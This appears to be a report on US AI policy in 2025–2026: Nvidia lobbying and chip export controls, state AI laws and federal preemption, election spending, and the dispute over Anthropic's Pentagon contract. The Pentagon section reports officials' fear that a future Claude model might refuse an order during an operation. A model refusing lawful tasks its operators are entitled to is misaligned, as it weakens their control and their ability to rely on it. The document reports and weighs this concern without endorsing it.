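| April 2025 | Huang attends a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club | Within days, officials require a licence for the H20 |
| July 2025 | Huang meets Trump | Officials promise licences for the H20 |
| August 2025 | Huang meets Trump again | Nvidia agrees to the 15% payment and licences follow |
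| Late 2025 | Nvidia lobbies against the Gain AI Act, and Huang meets Trump on 3 December | Congress drops the bill, and Trump allows H200 sales on 8 December |
| 2026 | Huang travels to China with Trump and attends the state dinner for Xi | Trump does not allow sales of Blackwell chips |
| November 2026 | Huang resigns on 12 November, then returns on 23 November at Trump's urging | BIS restricts remote access on 16 November and keeps the rule after his return |

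The Gain AI Act is the clearest case of influence. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wanted it to give American companies the chance to buy advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia led the successful effort to remove the bill from the annual defence act, with White House support. Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Microsoft had supported the bill, so the technology industry was divided, and the government sided with the company that had the best access to the president. By the tests described earlier, this makes lobbying the more likely explanation.

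Huang's comments on the bill also show how flexible Nvidia's idea of the national interest could be. At the end of 2025 he called the bill "detrimental" to the United States. A year later he told senators that Americans should always get the best chips first. When Banks pointed out the discrepancy, Huang said he did not recall his earlier comment and did not know the bill's details.

Timing alone suggests that Huang also influenced the H20 and H200 decisions, since each came within days of a meeting. But Trump had other reasons for them. In July 2025 Lutnick connected the H20 to negotiations over rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers need and China largely controls. The H200 decision also followed trade talks with China. Trump could announce new government revenue, and he said the policy would support American jobs. Officials may also have concluded that controlled sales would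 slow China's own chip industry, as Tom's Hardware reports. Huang probably gave Trump an argument for a concession that Trump already had reasons to make.

Warren suspects that Nvidia's money influenced Trump's decisions. She listed $1 million that Huang gave to Trump's inauguration, another $1 million for the April dinner and Nvidia's pledge of $25 million towards a White House ballroom, and said Trump owned tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* reports that Huang said he did not know of Trump's shares and did not believe that Trump expected anything in return for helping him regain his job. The gifts do not prove that Nvidia bought a decision, and the dinner did not prevent the H20 restriction.

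Lobbying is least useful for explaining policy on the most advanced chips. Nvidia asked to sell Blackwell chips to China, which would have been far more profitable than selling the H20, but did not get permission. Trump and Biden both kept the best American chips from China despite objections from Nvidia, which was for a time the world's most valuable company. Krasner would count the policy's persistence as evidence that officials defined the national interest for themselves.

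### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could rent them in other countries and train models there without importing anything. Since 2023, data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere had bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Southeast Asian countries became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

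BIS issued a rule against this practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that will give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP. The same applies to companies from 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran. Data centres that already sell this much access must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

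The limit equals about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of capacity, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Officials who wanted to stop only the largest training projects could have set a much higher limit.

According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a data centre needs no licence if it provides computing power only for systems that rank or suggest products and content, like those used by online shops and social media companies. This exception does not cover systems that generate new content. Officials were therefore willing to let Chinese companies use American chips to recommend videos, but not to train a chatbot. That fits a concern about more general AI better than a wish to harm Chinese business, although it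 doesn't show that anyone expects AGI.

The legal basis is uncertain. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no chips, software or technology. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. BIS now says its 2023 rule already covered much of this business, so companies that relied on the earlier advice may have broken the law without knowing it.

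Nvidia and outside analysts disagreed about how much revenue the company would lose. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had warned in July that the proposed restrictions could materially affect its business, but Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for chips. If she was right, the rule mainly moved computing power from Chinese customers to others.

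### Why the controls tightened

The obvious explanation is a scandal over Jensen Huang's connection with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia's chips and rents out computing power. *The New York Times* reported on the connection on 29 October 2026, and Jensen Huang later admitted an affair with her. They are not related. US officials suspect her of passing information to Beijing, which China denies. The attorney general said on 12 November that the Justice Department had not established whether she was a spy. Officials also suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Jensen Huang told senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so, and that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a smuggler.

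Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, said the controversy drove the new rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The timing supports him, since BIS issued the rule 18 days after the first report and four days after Huang resigned. But officials can hardly have written 132 pages of technical regulation from scratch in 18 days, and lawyers had long expected such a rule. The scandal more likely affected the rule's timing than the government's aims.

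Support for tighter controls was already growing before the scandal. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block some chip sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US trade representative had wanted restrictions on Megaspeed for months. Trump suggested that Lutnick had delayed them to avoid a "blow up" with China (Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*). BIS, part of Lutnick's department, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the remote access rule. In UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*, a former trade official says it is unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from a rule this way.

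So the supporters of denying China the chips were already in the government, and the scandal weakened the people who had held them back. China's refusal to buy many H200s may also have made the decision easier, because there was less trade to lose. On the day of the rule, Trump still defended sales of less advanced chips as "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

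### The bills in Congress

In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act. Shortly before Huang's public hearing began, Scott gave the last approval the bills needed, so Huang's testimony there cannot explain Scott's decision.

- The AI Overwatch Act, from Banks and Warren, would ban sales of chips at the level of Blackwell or above to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.
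- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips after export or monitor stocks of them, so that officials could detect smuggling.
- The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to limit sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and let the United States impose its own controls if they refused.

The first bill would make law a policy that Trump says he supports. It would change little about what Nvidia can sell now, but a president could no longer trade Blackwell chips for a concession on minerals or soybeans during those 18 months. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that the Commerce Department can currently allow such exports without asking Congress.

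Nvidia had started to make concessions. It announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to install software that can locate its chips, although an industry group it belongs to had argued that such tracking was untested and might not work. It also signalled that it was open to some export limits. By 4 December the bills had passed the stage of negotiations at which Nvidia had defeated the Gain AI Act a year earlier, but both chambers still had to vote on the defence act and Trump had to sign it.

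## State AI laws in the United States: from company request to presidential order

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for preemption, which means having federal law override state laws, and argued that state AI laws gave China an advantage. The Senate rejected a ban on such laws by 99 votes to 1 that July, and in December Trump tried to achieve much the same by executive order. A year later the states' laws on frontier models were still in place, and the three main bills in Congress would all let states set stricter rules than the federal government's.

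### What OpenAI asked for

The White House invited comments on its coming AI Action Plan and received more than 8,700, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*. In OpenAI's submission, Chris Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, wrote that American companies were approaching AGI and that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". China's 2030 target is for leadership in AI generally, not for AGI.

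Lehane proposed that companies voluntarily let the government study their models in return for protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. In an interview with Insurance Journal (2025), he suggested the AI Safety Institute as the main point of contact. According to a footnote in the submission, however, only Congress could override state laws.

He argued that state laws slow down American companies but not Chinese ones, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies. But a federal safety law would also be harder to enforce against DeepSeek than against OpenAI, so his argument supports weak rules at every level of government rather than national rules over state ones.

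Lehane also pointed to 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. By the end of 2025, the states had enacted 131 of 1,134 bills, or about 12%, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Lehane's example of a rule on frontier security was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. No state had a frontier safety law in March 2025, when OpenAI asked for protection from such laws.

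### How the requests fared in the Action Plan

Google also asked for preemption, but Anthropic did not and focused on security tests and export controls. The table compares the three companies' main requests with the plan the White House published in July 2025.

| Request | Company | Result in the Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Partly adopted: agencies should consider a state's AI rules when they award money, but should not interfere with "prudent" laws |
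| Government tests of frontier models for security risks | OpenAI, Anthropic | Adopted, through CAISI |
| Checks of foreign models for back doors | OpenAI | Adopted |
| A revised Diffusion Rule, with more countries in the top group | OpenAI | Ignored: the Commerce Department had already withdrawn the rule |
| Tighter controls on chips | Anthropic | Partly adopted: more enforcement and tracking of chips, although officials had just promised licences for the H20 |
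| Legal protection for training on copyrighted works | OpenAI, Google | Ignored, though Trump supported the idea in a speech that day |
| Faster permits for data centres and power supply | All three | Adopted |
| More use of AI by the government | All three | Adopted |
| Better data on how AI affects jobs | Anthropic | Adopted |

The companies did best where they agreed with each other and with the administration. Trump had wanted faster permits since his first day in office, so the plan's support for them is weak evidence that the companies influenced it. The companies did worse when others would have to give something up, as states would with preemption and authors with copyright.

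Lehane wanted officials to examine foreign models for "back doors or malign influence", and the plan gives CAISI a similar task in similar words. The submission also carried a notice that officials could reuse its contents without attribution. But security officials have used both phrases for years, so the plan's wording may not have come from OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told the White House it was "pleased" that the plan recognised AI's importance to American national interests.

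### The moratorium that the Senate removed

Preemption had supporters in Congress before OpenAI's letter. A House task force led by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had discussed it in a report in December 2024. In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill went well beyond Lehane's proposal, because it covered far more than frontier security and did not require companies to show the government anything in return.

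The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* reported that 260 state legislators from both parties wrote to Congress against the moratorium. In a poll it cited, 50% of Republican voters opposed the moratorium and 30% supported it. The companies were divided too. Dario Amodei argued against the moratorium in *The New York Times* and preferred a federal standard requiring developers to publish their safety policies.

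On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had proposed the amendment after a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz fell apart. She feared that states would lose laws protecting children and musicians. The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they had lost. Blackburn did not oppose a national rule, and according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 22 2026* (2026), she later drafted a bill to create one and put Trump's order into law.

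### Order 14365 and its legal means

Supporters tried again in the annual defence act, but negotiators left preemption out of the text they published in December 2025. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" and set out several ways to put pressure on states:

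1. The attorney general forms a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, for example for burdening trade between states.
2. The Commerce Department lists state laws that it considers "onerous".
3. States with such laws lose access to some federal broadband money, namely what remains after they have paid for building networks.
4. The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules.
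5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when existing federal law on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws.
6. Two White House advisers write a proposal for Congress.

None of these steps cancels a state law. A court has to agree that a law is invalid, and an agency can override state law only if Congress has given it the power. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". OpenAI had made nearly the same point in its footnote nine months earlier.

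Like OpenAI, Trump complained of a patchwork of state rules and described a race with adversaries, but he did not mention AGI. He added an objection of his own, that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI systems to give false answers. This fits his demand for AI free of "ideological bias", which he made before OpenAI sent its letter. The company's request and the order had the same target, but the evidence does not show that the request led to the order.

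### Utah, Colorado and the FTC

The first test came in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, had proposed a bill covering developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would have required the largest of these developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which had passed a House committee without dissent, died in the Senate.

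Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill* observed that AI companies did not seem particularly worried about the bill. If so, the White House had reasons of its own to oppose it. Officials may have wanted to keep a Republican state from setting a precedent that other Republican legislators could copy. The letter did not hurt Fiefia with Republican voters, and in June he defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

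In Colorado, Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI law. Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Polis already had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had delayed it once. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC complained that the replacement drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

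On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement. Under the proposal, federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no such power. The order has therefore worked mainly by discouraging legislators, and nobody yet knows whether courts would accept its legal theories.

### The arguments for one rule and for fifty

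A company trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rules for the whole country. California's legislators would then govern a technology used by Texans, who did not elect them. The federal government also has classified intelligence and specialist testers that no state can match.

Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, made a more practical case at a panel in December 2026. He cited online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). States might also define AI products differently. He thought small businesses would suffer most and might withdraw from some states.

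CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that some $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI. About 94% of the claimed saving therefore depends on the group's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity.

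Schruers's examples are stronger for chatbots and online services than for frontier safety. The main state laws on frontier models put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they hardly affect small businesses. The laws are also similar. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York proposed replacing her state's frontier bill with the exact wording of California's law, according to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*.

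The states' basic argument is that Congress has not acted. Fiefia, who spoke at the same panel, called the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments could guide a national law. He accepted that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wanted states to keep control of matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He also opposed a proposal to block state laws for three years, because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra appeared about three and a half years apart).

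Butler's position lies between the two. He wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them, and let courts settle any direct conflicts. This would give companies a common standard without Congress canceling state laws in advance. Schruers could object that the common standard would be the strictest one.

### Drafts of a federal law in 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress its own proposal for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, followed on 4 June with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. Development meant whatever a developer does before deployment, so states could still have regulated how people use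 AI.

In return, companies would have had to meet federal duties. This was closer to Lehane's exchange than the moratorium had been, but the duties were compulsory. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two trade associations supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and several consumer groups objected to preemption. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the clause in court against state laws that Congress had not meant to override.

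*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes how the draft was then split up. Eleven less contentious bills passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower clause that would have barred states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports, the main subjects of the state frontier laws.

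By then, the companies' message was changing. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump replied two days later by asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

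Trump mocked the leading laboratories for wanting rules, which he would have had little reason to do if he were just carrying out their wishes. By Krasner's reasoning, the refusal suggests that he opposed regulation for reasons of his own. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he regards the industry as critical for global competition and as an engine of the stock market. But other companies and investors still wanted light rules, and some were spending heavily on the midterm elections.

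### The rival campaign groups

Two networks of campaign groups spent money on AI policy in 2026. Both used super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wanted light federal regulation. Its main funders included Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Public First started a few months later to oppose it and supported stricter rules. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave $40 million to a related non-profit, Public First Action, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave this money on the condition that the non-profit not spend it on elections. The gift may still have helped indirectly if it freed other donors' money for campaigns.

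In September the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put contributions to such groups from AI developers and leading investors at more than $180 million. The dispute was partly between companies, because Brockman and Amodei run competing laboratories and each was paying to elect candidates who disagreed with the other about regulation.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City, where Alex Bores, who had written the state's frontier safety bill, was a candidate. Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, about 42% of their spending on all the primaries. Bores lost in June, but his defeat caused trouble for the winning side. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110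 Million Midterm Fight*.

NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and that 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate (85% against 59%) does not show that it was more effective. In South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, it spent more than $4.1 million on the Senate candidate Darline Graham, who lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* puts the sum at $4.8 million and attributes the spending to a closely linked group.

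The new members elected with Public First's help include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier law, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law. Democrats won both chambers in a national landslide, so it is hard to say how many of these candidates needed the money. Public opinion had also turned against AI, with two thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll expecting it to do society more harm than good.

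Donors also did not always get a politician who agreed with them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, wants "federal guardrails". The group may still get what it wants if Congress passes nothing. Its spokesman pointed out that a bill on AI needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one.

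### State laws and federal bills in December 2026

Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act after the election. On 19 November she proposed "floor preemption", under which a federal law replaces weaker state rules but leaves stronger ones in place. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York will give them 72 hours. A federal limit of seven days would therefore replace California's rule but not New York's. The July version of the bill might have preempted both.

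This test is harder to apply when a state is stricter in one respect and more lenient in another. A state might require annual audits but allow a month for incident reports. Someone would then have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

Two other proposals appeared alongside Trahan's, one from Senator Adam Schiff and one from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of the three bills, and Public First supported her campaign. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

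| | FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | MONITOR Act (Schiff) | SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rules for release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before every release of an advanced model | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

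The SAFE AI Act has the most to do with AGI. It would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep people in charge of research. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research, the route to superintelligence in *AI 2027*. But most of the act's measures would begin only after 18 months. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called the act "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

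None of the three is law, and Trump could veto any of them. With 56 Senate seats from January, Democrats would need at least four Republicans to end debate on a bill and eleven to override a veto.

State laws remain the only binding American rules written for frontier AI safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and protects employees who report serious dangers, according to the California State Senate. It creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. Developers must also assess risks from models they use only internally. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that no major developer was doing this in July 2025, when the law was still a bill. The requirement matters for AGI because a company would probably use an AGI system internally before selling it.

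New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes furthest. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* connects the Illinois bill with a year of efforts to prevent federal rules. On this view, companies that helped block a single national law now face several state laws.

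The administration is meanwhile asking for some of the same measures. Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. This request is backed only by the companies' promise to the White House, whereas Illinois's audit rule will be legally binding in 2028.

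## Anthropic and the Pentagon: when a company and the government disagree

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label it had normally reserved for suppliers from hostile countries. One federal court ruled that applying the label was illegal retaliation, and another upheld it under a different law. In December 2026 the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its own work, while other parts of the government were using Anthropic's strongest model.

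### The contract and the two limits

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won agreements with the same maximum value.

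Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, as well as weapons development, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision.

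In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required the term "any lawful use" in every Pentagon contract for AI services, not only Anthropic's.

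Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct autonomous warfare, though better models might be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, a problem that better models would make worse.

### The ultimatum and the designation

Relations worsened after a US military operation in January, which media reports in the court record identify as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In a comment to a software supplier, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later cited the comment as a reason for distrust. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

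On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting duty, to make the company supply Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat Claude as either too risky to use or too important to do without.

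Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access it wanted. The next afternoon, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to replace it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban covered even work unrelated to the military, such as an army boot supplier using Claude to write advertisements. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law allowed such a ban.

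Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memo, dated 2 March, in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Who should decide which lawful uses are acceptable

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders, unlike a supplier, answer to voters for how the country fights. Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do. If each AI company added its own limits, commanders would have to remember what they may use each model for, and might learn in an emergency that they had chosen the wrong one. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission whenever it wanted an exception. In an attack that lasts minutes, the delay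 could lead to deaths.

Pentagon officials also said they did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or use AI weapons without human involvement. If that was true, the two sides were arguing about who would have authority over later decisions, and no planned operation depended on the outcome of the dispute.

Anthropic argues that a supplier may choose what it sells and the government may buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company. Anthropic also knows its models' weaknesses better than a customer does, which matters most for the limit on weapons.

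The need for a limit on surveillance depends on whether "lawful" is a sufficient safeguard. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, told the appeals court in Washington that it is not, because existing law does not adequately protect people when agencies apply AI to the immense amounts of data they hold. For example, an agency might lawfully buy phone location records from a data broker. A few analysts could use them to follow dozens of people, while an AI system could follow millions and note who attends which church or protest.

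Both arguments have a weakness. The officials who decide whether a secret operation is lawful usually work for the president who wants it, so voters may never learn about the decision. But Amodei is unelected too, and a company that can refuse to help with surveillance for good reasons can also refuse to help with legitimate defence for bad ones. Competition protects the country from this only while it has other suppliers.

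Congress could settle the question by writing the limits into law. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced a bill in March to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for autonomous killing and for surveillance of Americans. Such a law would apply to every supplier's models, and it would answer the Pentagon's main objection because elected politicians would set the limits. Other senators were more concerned with how Hegseth had behaved. The Republican Thom Tillis criticised the Pentagon for arguing with a strategic supplier in public, and the Democrat Mark Warner questioned whether the decision was based on analysis or politics.

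### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to all lawful uses in classified systems a few days before the ultimatum expired. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours of Hegseth's post.

OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic, and a third against automated high-stakes decisions about people. The part of the contract it published bars the Pentagon from using its models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, the two sides added a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also kept its models on cloud servers, where it could run its own safety software.

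OpenAI's published limit on weapons refers to Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can loosen it by changing that policy. Anthropic's limit would have stayed in place until Anthropic agreed to drop it. This difference could explain why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's red lines but punished Anthropic for its own. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater," though Anthropic had just lost the customer to OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly opposed the designation.

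### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company had to challenge the two designations in different courts. It sued in both on 9 March. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the second designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a conflict. The table compares the final rulings.

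| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
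| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, by two votes to one |

The D.C. Circuit's decision depended on the word "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He did not doubt that the company had "noble intentions", but thought the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that, by this reasoning, a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay might also count as a risk.

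Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier also thought the majority had relied too much on a dictionary and too little on the threats Congress had described (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

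The courts also relied on different facts about the technology. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, because the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The remaining fear was that a future version might refuse an order and a weapon would "fail to engage". Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every version before using it and decides when to install a new one. Her answer is convincing for tasks that testers can foresee, but no test covers everything a commander might ask for in a war.

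### Retaliation or a contract dispute

Both courts considered whether Hegseth had punished Anthropic for its opinions, which the US Constitution forbids. They drew opposite conclusions from nearly the same sequence of events.

Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and that the Pentagon had still given it a contract. Officials kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on military AI, and acted only when he refused their term, according to the passage in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin noted that Anthropic had kept the same two limits for two years while the Pentagon praised and vetted it. In her account, nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers had reported the disagreement.

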